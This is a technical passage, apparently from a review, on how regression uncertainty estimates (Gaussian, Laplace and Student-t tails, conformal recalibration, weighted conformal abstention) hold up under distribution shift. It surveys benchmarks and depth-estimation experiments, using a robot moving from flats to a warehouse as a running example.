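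If a shift doubles the noise but the predicted scale stays the same, the true chance is 1 in 160. The Student-t probability is too low by a factor of about 9, the Laplace by about 15, and the Gaussian by more than 20,000. Only the Gaussian leads to the wrong decision. A heavy tail makes probabilities far from the prediction much less sensitive to errors in the scale, though it does not correct those errors.

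A Student-t is an average of Gaussians with different variances, so it already allows for some uncertainty about the right variance. Detlefsen and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, because there are often too few observations near an input to estimate its variance. But a fixed $\nu$ cannot increase that allowance on inputs where the variance is harder to estimate.

The Student-t widens the interval on every input, including familiar ones. For the pixel, a 99.9% interval extends 33 centimetres to each side under the Gaussian and 53 under the Student-t. A robot that keeps clear of the whole interval must therefore stop 20 centimetres earlier at every wall under the Student-t. If the noise really is Gaussian and the scale is right, almost all of that extra distance is unnecessary.

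If 5% of inputs are unfamiliar, doubling the Gaussian scale on only those inputs raises the average interval width by 5%, while switching every input to the Student-t raises it by 62%. After the shift of three standard deviations, the doubled Gaussian also has higher coverage than the Student-t at the 99.9% level. This comparison assumes that the model can detect unfamiliar inputs. If it can't, a heavy tail is a reasonable precaution for decisions at the 99% level and above, but is of little use for a 90% or 95% interval.

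## Measuring coverage under shift, recalibrating and abstaining

A random held-out split cannot show how well prediction intervals will work after a shift, because its test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. A more useful test holds out data that differ from the training data in the way future data probably will. This test also shows how reliable recalibration is, which adjusts interval widths to match errors on held-out data.

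### Building a shift test

The first step is to pick a variable that will change in use and sort the data by it. For a robot moving from flats to a warehouse, this could be room length. Lawal and colleagues compare three ways of splitting the sorted data. In the random split, the training and test data both come from below a threshold, here the shorter rooms. Under "soft shift", rooms of any length can appear in either set, but long rooms are more likely to be in the test set. Under "hard shift", the model trains on rooms below the threshold and the test set contains only longer ones.

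For the soft shift, they put each observation in the training pool with probability

$$\pi(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{1.5\,z(v)}}$$

where $v$ is the sorting variable and $z(v)$ is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. A room one standard deviation longer than average has an 18% chance of entering the training pool, and a room one standard deviation shorter has an 82% chance. If $v$ is itself a model input, this selection changes only the input distribution and produces a pure covariate shift. Sorting by date is different, because a later test set may also contain sensor drift, which is a conditional shift.

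The hard-shift comparison should use the same fitted model on the random and shifted test sets, so that any difference comes from the data. Tuning should use only the training pool, because outcomes from the warehouse aren't available before the robot arrives. All photographs from one building should be on the same side of the split. A full report gives average coverage, coverage in subgroups and interval width.

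### Conformal recalibration of standardised residuals

Suppose held-out data show that a model's 90% intervals cover only 80% of outcomes. Split conformal prediction corrects the width without assuming any distribution family. After training, take $n$ calibration pairs that played no part in the fit and divide each absolute residual by its predicted scale:

$$V_i=\frac{|y_i-\mu(x_i)|}{s(x_i)}$$

Sort these scores and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, with $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. The interval for a new input is then

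$$\mu(x)\pm\hat q\,s(x)$$

With 999 calibration readings and a nominal level of 90%, $\hat q$ is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 2.1, the prediction interval for a pixel with a predicted standard deviation of 10 centimetres has a half-width of 21 centimetres, compared with 16.4 centimetres from the Gaussian formula.

The guarantee requires the calibration pairs and the new pair to be exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. This probability is an average over calibration sets. For a single set, the true coverage of a 90% interval typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point with 999 readings and three points with 99.

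The recalibrated interval does not use the family's quantile. If a Gaussian model and a Student-t model with $\nu=5$ have the same location and variance on every input, each $\tau$ is 0.77 times the matching $\sigma$. The Student-t scores and their $\hat q$ are then both 1.29 times as large as the Gaussian ones, so the two intervals are identical. The choice of tail therefore affects the interval only through the locations and scales that training produced. Only the relative sizes of the scales across inputs matter, because a common factor cancels.

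Dividing by $\tau$ ignores any variation in $\nu$ between inputs. An alternative score is $|2F(y_i\mid x_i)-1|$, where $F$ is the predicted cumulative distribution function. If $\nu$ is fixed, this score gives the same interval as before because it ranks the residuals in the same order, but if $\nu$ varies, the predicted tails affect the interval's width.

Very high nominal levels can also require a tail assumption. Without one, a finite interval requires at least 19 calibration readings at 95%, 99 at 99% and 999 at 99.9%. With exactly 999 readings, the 99.9% interval depends on the largest score, which may be a Kinect fault.

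Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) instead starts from any interval $[l,u]$, scores each calibration outcome by $\max(l-y,\,y-u)$, and moves both ends outward by the same quantile $Q$ of these scores. If the starting interval is $\mu\pm q_\alpha\sigma$, the final half-width is $q_\alpha\sigma+Q$, so the family's quantile $q_\alpha$ still determines how strongly the width varies with $\sigma$. At 90%, the choice of family makes little difference, because the three families have nearly equal quantiles at equal variance.

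Exchangeability can fail even without a shift. Lawal and colleagues predicted the remaining life of turbofan engines from repeated sensor readings, and tried choosing the calibration data by row instead of by engine. Most calibration rows then came from engines that were also in the training data, which made the residuals too small. For a constant-width conformal method, coverage of 95% intervals on new engines fell from 96% to 90% overall, and from 90% to 78% in the group of engine lifetimes with the lowest coverage. The intervals were also about a quarter narrower, so checking only their width would have made them look better.

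### Twelve methods on seven engineering datasets

In their main experiment, Lawal and colleagues applied all three splits to seven public datasets. The last column of the table gives the median factor by which the root mean square error of the point predictions grew under hard shift.

| Dataset | Outcome | Training data | Hard-shift test data | Error growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Cured for up to 28 days | Cured for longer | 3.6 |
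| Energy | Heating load | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6 |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4 |
| Yacht | Hull resistance | Froude number (relative speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 | 70 |
| Naval | Gas turbine compressor decay | Up to 21 knots | 24–27 knots | 14 |
| Turbofan | Remaining engine life | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults | 1.4 |
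| Air quality | Carbon monoxide | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 | 2 |

They compared 12 methods, all with 95% intervals and five random seeds per dataset. Five predict a Gaussian: a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network, Monte Carlo dropout (which averages repeated passes through a network with random units switched off), an ensemble of five networks, and NGBoost, which uses boosted trees. Three predict quantiles directly, using a random forest, boosted trees or a network. The other four are conformal. Split conformal puts a constant-width interval around a boosted-tree prediction, and the conformal Gaussian process uses the standardised residuals described above. CQR adjusts the quantiles from boosted trees. Weighted CQR does the same but gives the calibration data unequal weights, and it is the only one of the 12 methods that can abstain.

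The next table gives coverage averaged over the seven datasets. The last column is the average interval width under hard shift, as a fraction of the range of outcomes.

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
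| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Boosted quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| CQR | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
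| Weighted CQR (answered inputs only) | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 0.36 |

On the random split, every conformal method covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that never abstain averaged between 40% and 75% coverage. Split conformal's coverage fell from 96% to 48%, even though its guarantee had held almost exactly on the random split.

Under soft shift, average coverage fell much less, but most methods covered 5 to 10 percentage points less in their worst subgroup than on average. For the concrete, yacht and naval turbine datasets, the subgroups were bands of the shift variable, so comparing them shows how coverage changes towards the edge of the training data.

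Coverage under hard shift was much lower when the test inputs lay beyond the training range. It averaged 46% on the five datasets where this happened and 81% on the turbofan and air quality data, where the inputs overlapped the training range but their relation to the outcome changed. Across the 77 combinations of method and dataset, the growth in point error had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the loss of coverage. But split conformal, NGBoost and the quantile forest, which had the smallest point errors under hard shift, covered only 40% to 55% of outcomes because their intervals did not widen as their errors grew.

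These experiments do not test the tail assumption, because all five parametric methods are Gaussian. All the intervals are at the 95% level, and a Student-t interval with $\nu=5$ and the same variance would be only 2% wider. A heavier tail at the same predicted scale therefore could not have raised coverage from 40% or 60% to 95%. Training with a Laplace or Student-t likelihood might have produced different locations and scales, but the benchmark includes no such models.

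#### Tuning on the training data

Lawal and colleagues chose each method's settings by the interval score on a held-out part of the training pool. The rank correlation between improvement on that part and improvement on the test set was 0.33 on the random split, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. The tuned model beat the default settings in 59% of cases on the random split, 58% under soft shift and 49%, about chance level, under hard shift.

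That average combines large effects in opposite directions. On the naval data, tuning replaced the Gaussian process's default kernel, and the conformal version's coverage fell from 100% to 54%. On the heating data, coverage rose from 25% to 72%. The validation data could not identify the better kernel because the kernels differ mainly in their assumptions about the region without data.

No method had the best interval score on more than two of the seven datasets, and a test found no consistent differences in the methods' ranks under hard shift ($p=0.63$). With so few datasets, the test could detect only large differences, so some methods may still be better than others. Given these results, no method can be relied on without testing it under shift.

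### An earlier benchmark on images

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, found similar failures in networks that predict a number from an image. Their benchmark has eight datasets, two synthetic and six real. For example, one network learns to estimate the volume of the heart's left ventricle from ultrasound frames taken at the end of a contraction, and is tested on frames taken just before one, when the volume is larger. Another learns to measure the area covered by buildings in two dense American cities and is tested on a more rural part of Europe.

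The study compared a constant-width conformal method, a Gaussian network, quantile regression, and ensembles of ordinary and of Gaussian networks. The Gaussian was the only parametric likelihood tested. Every method was recalibrated on validation data with the additive correction from conformalized quantile regression (CQR), so that its 90% intervals covered exactly 90% of that data. Replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace or Student-t with the same predicted variances would have changed the intervals very little, because the half-widths before recalibration would have differed by at most 5% and recalibration would have removed part of that difference.

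Without a shift, all five methods covered close to 90% of test outcomes. In one synthetic task, counting cells in microscope images, the training images had 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200. Coverage dropped to about 54% for the Gaussian network and 59% for the Gaussian ensemble. Coverage fell each time Gustafsson and colleagues narrowed the range of training counts, from 1 to 200 down to 50 to 150.

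None of the five methods reached 90% coverage on any of the six real datasets. Coverage was 82% to 89% for brain tumours and for wealth estimated from satellite images, 60% to 80% for heart volumes, and mostly 55% to 70% for cell nuclei in tissue samples from different hospitals. The tumour data came from a random split of the scans, so their shift was small. On the nuclei, the constant-width conformal intervals had the best coverage by a clear margin. Intervals whose width varies with the input can therefore have lower coverage after a shift than fixed-width ones, presumably because the network predicts small scales for some of the images it gets wrong. Results were similar at target coverages of 80% and 95%.

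### Student-t mixtures in forecasting

Wood, Zohren and Roberts (2026) compare tails for time series in *DeRegiME*, a comparison missing from both benchmarks. They trained models on the earlier part of each of ten series, including electricity demand, exchange rates and flu cases, and tested them on the final 20%. For the Nasdaq share index, the training data ended in 2014 and the test data ran from the end of 2017 to 2024, a period that included the COVID-19 crash and the later rise in interest rates. The compared models used the same kind of network to process past values but differed in how they turned its output into a distribution.

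With the main network, a plain Student-t output had a lower NLL than a Gaussian output on nine of the ten series, with a median difference of about 0.10 per outcome. The two were almost equal on the tenth, Nasdaq, though the Student-t had a lower NLL there with two other networks. The Student-t had a lower CRPS on only seven series, and the two outputs' CRPS differed by less than 3% on all but one series.

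A lower NLL for the Student-t after a shift does not prove that the noise has heavy tails. Suppose the noise is Gaussian but has twice the predicted standard deviation. A Student-t with $\nu=5$ and the same predicted variance then has a lower NLL than the Gaussian by about 0.29 per outcome, because it penalises large errors less. If the standard deviation is only 1.5 times the predicted value, the two NLLs are about equal. Predicted scales that were too small by a factor between 1.5 and 2 could therefore explain the median difference on their own. The 95% intervals from both families would then contain far fewer than 95% of outcomes, and the NLL comparison would not detect this.

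DeRegiME predicts a mixture of up to 16 Student-t distributions, whose weights depend on recent values and on how far ahead the forecast is. One component can represent calm periods and another turbulent ones. The method keeps each $\nu$ between 4 and 100, so the variance is always finite. A Gaussian process adds a correction to the predicted mean. Wood and colleagues report that DeRegiME improved NLL by an average of 20.3% over the plain Student-t across three networks, but a percentage change in NLL depends on the units of the outcome. The absolute gain with the main network was about 0.06 per outcome, and the mixture was better on seven of the ten series. The CRPS improved by 3.0% across the three networks.

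Their comparisons with Gaussian versions are more informative about the tail. Replacing each Student-t component with a Gaussian raised the CRPS by 1.5%, whereas replacing the whole mixture with one Gaussian, using a weighted average of the variances, raised it by 6.4%. The NLL also worsened in both cases, and more in the second. A mixture of Gaussians with different variances already produces more extreme outcomes than a single Gaussian, so most of the benefit seems to come from letting the forecast combine several possible noise levels, and less from the Student-t components.

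All of the test data came from later periods, and there was no random split for comparison, so the Student-t may have helped because conditions changed or because these series have extreme values in every period. The scores also do not show whether a particular interval reached its nominal coverage.

#### When the training data limit the outcome

Some flexible models avoid choosing a tail by setting the density to zero outside a bounded range of outcomes. In *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling*, Paulin, Jung and Benczúr (2026) use such a model to estimate the redshift of galaxies, which indicates their distance, from their brightness in a few colours. The model can learn densities of almost any shape, including ones with two peaks, but only within the range it takes from the training data.

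On test galaxies from the same distribution as the training data, the method was competitive with the best alternatives. Under covariate shift it did worse than a pretrained model for tabular data and failed on one shifted set. A few test redshifts also lay outside the range the model allows. A single such outcome makes the average NLL infinite, and no interval built from the model's quantiles can contain it, even at a level of 99.99%. Recalibrating with the score $|2F-1|$ doesn't help, because it only selects different quantiles within the same range. The additive correction of CQR can extend the interval beyond that range, but only by an amount determined by the calibration errors.

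### Weighting the calibration data

Conformal prediction fails after a shift because the new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores. If depth readings move three predicted standard deviations away from the prediction, nearly every new score is larger than most calibration scores. If a Gaussian model was correct before the shift, recalibrating it on old data barely changes its 90% interval, and coverage still falls to 9%.

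Under covariate shift, one can repair this by giving more weight to calibration inputs that are common in the new setting. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. The weight is the density ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

and the threshold for a new input $x$ is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,V_i\le t}w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x)}\ge 1-\alpha$$

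The denominator includes the new input's own weight because that input's score is unknown and could be the largest. If all weights are equal, the rule reduces to ordinary conformal prediction. The coverage guarantee holds again after the shift if the true density ratio is known and every new input could also have occurred in training.

In the earlier robot example, long corridors and aisles make up 1% of the photographs in the flats and half of those in the warehouse, and the 90% intervals cover only half the readings in them. The density ratio is $0.5/0.01=50$ for a photograph of a corridor or aisle and $0.5/0.99\approx0.5$ for any other. If the errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, and calibration data are plentiful, weighting increases $\hat q$ from 1.64 to about 3.14 and restores 90% coverage overall. But the intervals now cover about 80% of readings in the aisles and 99.8% elsewhere.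 The guarantee applies only to average coverage, and correcting this difference would require better predicted scales.

The density ratio is usually unknown, but estimating it requires only inputs. Lawal and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the training inputs from the new ones and converted its predicted probabilities into weights.

#### Effective sample size and infinite intervals

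Weighting makes the calibration set behave like a smaller one. The effective sample size is

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

The robot example has one reading from each of 1,000 photographs, ten of which show corridors. Its effective sample size (ESS) is about 40 because those ten photographs carry half of the total weight.

If the new input's own weight is too large, no finite threshold satisfies the rule. The interval is then infinite, which means that the method abstains. This happens when

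$$w(x)>\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sum_i w(x_i)$$

At the 95% level, the limit is one nineteenth of the total calibration weight. The total in the example is 1,000, so the limit is about 53, and an aisle photograph with weight 50 is just below it. The threshold for that photograph must then be at least the largest of the ten corridor scores. At the 99% level, the limit is about 10, so the method abstains on every aisle photograph but no others.

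The next table shows how often weighted CQR abstained in the experiments of Lawal and colleagues, and its coverage on the remaining inputs.

| Dataset | Soft shift: ESS | Abstained | Coverage | Hard shift: ESS | Abstained | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
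| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | – |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | – |
| Turbofan | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under soft shift, weighting worked well when the ESS was above 100. On the six datasets where the selection formula applied, it raised average coverage from 91% to 95% and worst-subgroup coverage from 83% to 92%, compared with the same CQR model without weights. When the ESS was lower, the weighted model often abstained. Using the exact density ratio, known from the selection formula, slightly increased abstention (from 26% of inputs to 28%), so poor estimates of the ratio were not the cause. More calibration data would help here, but a better classifier probably would not.

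Under hard shift, the method abstained on an average of 98% of inputs across the five datasets whose test inputs lay beyond the training range. Abstaining is the right response there because the true density ratio is infinite. The ESS alone would not have given a clear warning, since it was 86 on the naval data, where the method abstained on every input, and was higher under hard shift than under soft shift on the concrete data. The ESS describes only the calibration weights, so it should be read together with the weight of the new input.

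The few answers the method gave under hard shift were not always reliable. On concrete, it answered 3% of inputs, about eight per run, and its intervals contained the true value for 67% of them. With an exact density ratio, it would have abstained on all of these inputs, so the classifier must have underestimated their weights.

### Abstaining as part of the prediction

An infinite interval counts as a success under the coverage guarantee because it contains every possible outcome. If a method with 95% intervals abstains on 54% of inputs by returning infinite intervals, it could miss the outcome on about 11% of the inputs it answers and still satisfy the guarantee. Coverage on answered inputs therefore needs to appear next to the abstention rate. Someone also has to decide what to do when the method abstains. The robot could slow down and take a reading with another sensor, while an engineer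 might use a conservative safety margin or order a laboratory test.

A model can also abstain on unusual inputs, without any reweighting. Gustafsson and colleagues scored each image by how unusual its internal network features were, and rejected any image that scored above 95% of the validation images. On the cell-counting task, this raised the Gaussian network's coverage from about 54% to 89%, but only 54% of the images received a prediction. On the heart images, the method flagged 29% of the test set as unusual, but removing those images only increased coverage from 73% to 75%.

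Using the predicted Gaussian variance as the score improved coverage only slightly, even on the synthetic data. A network that is overconfident about an image usually predicts a small variance for it, so this score accepts many of the images that most need to be rejected. Anyone planning to abstain should check on a shifted test set that coverage improves among the accepted inputs, because a falling answer rate alone does not show this.

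### When the inputs do not reveal the shift

Weighting by inputs cannot correct for a conditional shift. If the robot's depth sensor drifts and the photographs stay the same, the density ratio is 1 everywhere. Weighted conformal prediction then gives the same intervals as the unweighted method and abstains only if the calibration set is too small.

In the air quality data, a real example, the model estimates carbon monoxide from a cheap sensor, with a certified analyser as the reference. At most 1.6% of the winter inputs were outside the training range on any one feature, but the cold and the ageing of the sensor changed the relation between its signal and the gas. In one run, the Gaussian process's 95% intervals covered 93% to 97% of held-out hours before December, but 69% to 74% in each month from December to March. Weighted CQR gave answers for about a third of the winter hours and covered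 95% of those. The theory does not guarantee this coverage, and a different change in the sensor could have made the same answers wrong.

In principle, weights that depend on both the input and the outcome would restore the coverage guarantee. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) explains why new inputs alone cannot determine such weights. If input and outcome are independent, for example, the outcome distribution can change in any way without affecting the inputs, so more unlabelled data would not help.

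Choi therefore studies a method that assumes a form for the shift. The density ratio is proportional to $e^{\beta^\top\phi(x,y)}$, where the user chooses the features $\phi$. The method fits the coefficients $\beta$ to best reproduce the new input distribution. If the sensor drifts but the photographs don't change, assuming no shift already reproduces the input distribution perfectly, so the inputs provide no evidence for a correction.

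The estimated ratio can also be used to reweight the predictive distribution, but the tail determines whether the result can be normalised. Multiplying a Gaussian density by $e^{\beta y}$ and normalising it moves its mean by $\beta\sigma^2$. With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, $\beta=30$ per metre moves a prediction by 30 centimetres. A Laplace density with the same variance can be normalised after this multiplication only if $|\beta|$ is below $1/b\approx14$ per metre, since the integral is infinite otherwise. For a Student-t the integral is infinite for every non-zero $\beta$. Correcting a heavy-tailed model this way therefore requires features that grow more slowly than $y$.

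In a simulation where the assumed form was correct and the inputs were informative about the shift, reshaping the distribution made prediction sets about 30% shorter than weighting alone and kept coverage close to nominal. When the inputs carried little information about the change in outcomes, coverage fell substantially. Choi found no consistent benefit on real data. There is no established way to tell from unlabelled data which case applies.

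With 19 exchangeable labelled readings from the warehouse, ordinary conformal prediction gives a finite 95% interval that is valid there on average even if the sensor has drifted, which is not possible from the inputs alone. The threshold is the largest of the 19 scores, so the interval may be very wide, but a good predicted scale helps to keep it narrow where the model is accurate. In the engineering benchmark, the ensemble's interval widths still had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with its errors under hard shift, although coverage was only 60%. Such scales may be good candidates for recalibration on new outcomes, but Lawal and colleagues did not test this.

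## Flagging unfamiliar inputs from one model's predicted spread

Nineteen depth readings from the warehouse would be enough for valid 95% intervals there, but the robot needs a warning before it has collected any, when its operator has only the photographs and the network's predictions. A distributional network already predicts a spread for each photograph, so the simplest warning is to flag photographs with an unusually large spread. This works only if the network predicts larger spreads for unfamiliar photographs, and ordinary likelihood training does not ensure this.

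### From a predicted distribution to a flag

The user first chooses a score that summarises the spread, such as the scale, the variance, the width of the 90% interval or the entropy. The user then computes this score for held-out photographs from the flats and takes, say, the 95th percentile as the threshold. In use, any photograph that scores above the threshold is flagged.

The user chooses the threshold so that about 5% of familiar photographs will raise a flag. With 1,000 independent held-out photographs, the true false-alarm rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points, and with 100 by about two points. The share of unfamiliar photographs the detector will catch also depends on what those photographs are like, and the user may not have any yet.

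### Why changing the family leaves the flags unchanged

Entropy is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of outcomes drawn from the predicted distribution itself:

$$H=\mathbb E\left[-\log p(y\mid x)\right]$$

For a Gaussian, the average of $(y-\mu)^2$ is $\sigma^2$, so the residual term $(y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ averages one half. For a Laplace, the average of $|y-\mu|$ is $b$, so the residual term averages one. Adding the log-scale terms gives

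$$H_{\text{Gauss}}=\log\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right)+\tfrac12=\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2),\qquad H_{\text{Laplace}}=1+\log(2b)$$

For a Student-t, the standardised residual $(y-\mu)/\tau$ has a distribution that depends only on $\nu$. Everything except $\log\tau$ therefore averages to a constant for each $\nu$:

$$H_t=\log\tau+c(\nu),\qquad c(\nu)=\tfrac{\nu+1}{2}\left[\psi\left(\tfrac{\nu+1}{2}\right)-\psi\left(\tfrac{\nu}{2}\right)\right]+\log\left(\sqrt{\nu}\,B\left(\tfrac{\nu}{2},\tfrac12\right)\right)$$

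Here $\psi$ is the digamma function and $B$ the beta function. At $\nu=5$ the constant is about 1.63.

For a pixel with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the entropy is 3.72 for the Gaussian, 3.65 for the Laplace and 3.67 for the Student-t with $\nu=5$. Doubling the scale adds $\log 2\approx0.69$ to each entropy.

With $\nu$ fixed, the variance and the interval width also depend only on the scale, and both increase with it. All these scores therefore rank inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of held-out scores, they also flag the same inputs. Relabeling the scales from a trained Laplace network as Student-t scales changes every 99% interval but leaves the set of flagged inputs unchanged.

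The choice of family can therefore affect detection only if training under a different likelihood produces different scales or the network predicts a $\nu$ that varies with the input.

A depth network predicts one distribution per pixel, so the user has to combine them into a score for the photograph. *Deep Evidential Learning for Bayesian Quantile Regression*, for example, averages the entropy over each image. The choice of score now affects the ranking, although the distribution family still doesn't. Suppose one photograph has a predicted standard deviation of 10 centimetres everywhere, while another has 5 centimetres on 90% of its pixels and 40 on the rest. The first has the higher average entropy, but the second has the higher average variance (182 against 100 square centimetres). A comparison between families should therefore use the same score for both.

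### When the tail weight varies between inputs

If a Student-t network predicts $\nu$ for each input, as Pourkamali-Anaraki's does, the ranking of even single outcomes can depend on the score used. The table compares two predictions, with all values in centimetres except the entropy.

| Score | $\tau=10$, $\nu=10$ | $\tau=7$, $\nu=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| 90% half-width | 18.1 | 16.5 |
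| 95% half-width | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 99% half-width | 31.7 | 40.9 |
| Standard deviation | 11.2 | 12.1 |

The entropy and the 90% interval rank the prediction with the larger scale higher, while the 99% interval and the standard deviation rank the one with the heavier tail higher. Entropy depends only weakly on $\nu$. Lowering $\nu$ from 5 to 2 at a fixed scale raises entropy by 0.33, the same as increasing the scale by 40%, but makes the variance infinite. Variance is a poor score for such networks because it gives every input with $\nu\le2$ the same infinite score.

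The same applies to any family whose shape varies with the input. *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes* describes a mixture of Gaussians with the same mean but different widths, where both the widths and the weights depend on the input. Such a model can produce heavier tails for some inputs than for others, but nothing in its training ensures that those inputs are the unfamiliar ones.

### How faulty labels can blur the ranking

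The family's other possible effect comes through the learned scales, and is easiest to see when some training labels are faulty. Suppose depth errors in the flats have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, but on some kinds of photograph 5% of the Kinect readings are wrong by a metre. Suppose also that for street photographs the network predicts a scale that would suit Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The fitted scales, in centimetres, are then as follows.

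| Photograph | Gaussian $\sigma$ | Laplace $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, no faults | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Flat, 5% faults | 24.4 | 12.6 |
| Street | 20.0 | 16.0 |

The Gaussian network predicts a larger spread for the indoor photographs, whose labels are prone to faults, than for the street. The Laplace network still predicts the largest spread for the street, because a fault affects its scale through the absolute error rather than the squared error. This advantage disappears if the labels are clean. It also disappears if every photograph has the same share of faults, because the Gaussian scales then all grow but stay in the same order.

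### Depth networks trained on faulty labels

The main experimental evidence that a heavier tail improves detection comes from Nair and colleagues, presented at an AI safety workshop in 2022. They first tested outliers on a sine curve whose noise increases along the horizontal axis, raising the share of outliers in steps from zero to 50%. At 10% outliers, the predictions of a Gaussian network and of an ensemble broke down, as did the uncertainty estimates of evidential regression, in which a network predicts a distribution over a Gaussian's mean and variance. The Laplace network gave the best predictions and uncertainty estimates. It had no such advantage on nine standard regression datasets, where its root mean square error was statistically comparable to that of the other methods on eight datasets and its interval score was comparable on all nine.

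Nair and colleagues trained Gaussian, Laplace and evidential networks to predict depth from 27,000 indoor images in the public NYU Depth v2 dataset. They added their simulated faults to a version of the dataset with the missing depths already filled in, so they could also train on clean labels for comparison. The faults made all three networks worse. The evidential network's squared error rose sharply, the Gaussian network's interval score changed the most, and the Laplace network changed least overall.

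They then gave the fault-trained networks images from ApolloScape, a dataset of street scenes for self-driving research, and compared the entropies with those for indoor test images. They report that only the Laplace network separated the two groups and that the evidential network did worst. The entropy formula cannot change how inputs rank by predicted scale, so the difference between the Gaussian and Laplace results must come from the scales the networks learned.

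A blurred ranking like the one in the table above would explain this, and another of their tests is consistent with that explanation. They altered indoor images slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. At low levels of alteration, the Gaussian network's entropies were more widely spread, with high uncertainty even for unaltered images. Street images are harder to pick out if familiar images have such a wide range of scores. This evidence is indirect, because they did not measure whether the high-entropy indoor images were the fault-prone ones.

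#### The limits of the result

The comparison used three training runs per method and one set of unfamiliar images. Nair and colleagues show the result as box plots, without an AUROC. Each box covers only the middle half of the scores, so whether two boxes overlap is a weak guide to the AUROC. It can be as low as 0.56 when the boxes do not overlap and as high as 0.94 when they do. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, boxes that just touch correspond to an AUROC of about 0.83. The Gaussian network may therefore have been a usable detector even though its boxes overlapped.

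The more important gap is that Nair and colleagues compared clean and faulty labels for prediction error and interval score but not for detection. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether the Laplace would separate indoor from street images better than the Gaussian when the labels are clean.

### Results with clean labels

*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) introduced the test, with indoor images for training and ApolloScape street images as the unfamiliar inputs. Its evidential networks, trained without simulated faults, predicted higher entropy on the street images. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) uses the same set-up and describes how the missing depths were filled in before training. *Deep Evidential Learning for Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2023) also found that entropy rose distinctly on ApolloScape for every method it compared.

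The faulty labels may therefore have caused the evidential network to fail in the experiment by Nair and colleagues. However, *Probabilistic MIMO U-Net* (Baumann, Roßberg and Schmitt, 2023) found only a modest separation for evidential regression with the original preprocessing, so the method may be an unreliable detector even with clean labels.

*Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (Bramlage and Curio, 2025) provides the best evidence that a Gaussian's predicted variance can flag unfamiliar inputs. Bramlage and Curio trained a depth network with squared error and froze it. They then trained a second network on about 3,000 of the training images to predict a Gaussian variance for each pixel from the photograph and the predicted depth map. The AUROC was 0.79 on mirrored indoor photographs, which neither network had seen, and slightly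 higher on ApolloScape. An ensemble of Gaussian networks reached 0.97 on the mirrored photographs.

In a separate experiment with shorter training, they randomly mirrored half of the second network's training images. The AUROC on ApolloScape rose from 0.6 to 0.99 for their largest model and from 0.5 to 0.9 for their smallest. The frozen network makes larger errors on mirrored rooms, so the second network trains on examples of bad depth maps. It can then predict a large variance for the bad depth maps of streets, although it never trained on a street. The likelihood was Gaussian throughout, so on this pair of datasets, changing the training images raised the AUROC by about 0.4 without any change to the tail.

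Bramlage and Curio also tried a generalised Gaussian, a family that includes the Gaussian and the Laplace as special cases. On indoor test images, its more flexible tail did not improve the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and error, which was 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the plain Gaussian.

*Density-Regression* (2024) also kept the tail assumption unchanged, but made the predicted spread grow with the input's distance from the training data. Its calibration error on ApolloScape was the lowest among the methods the paper compared.

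### Who has used the claim

Baumann and colleagues adopted the Laplace distribution partly because Nair and colleagues had reported that it separated unfamiliar images better. Baumann and colleagues' networks predicted more uncertainty on ApolloScape, but they had no Gaussian version for comparison, and their score also included disagreement between two subnetworks. Their result is therefore consistent with Nair and colleagues' finding but does not replicate it.

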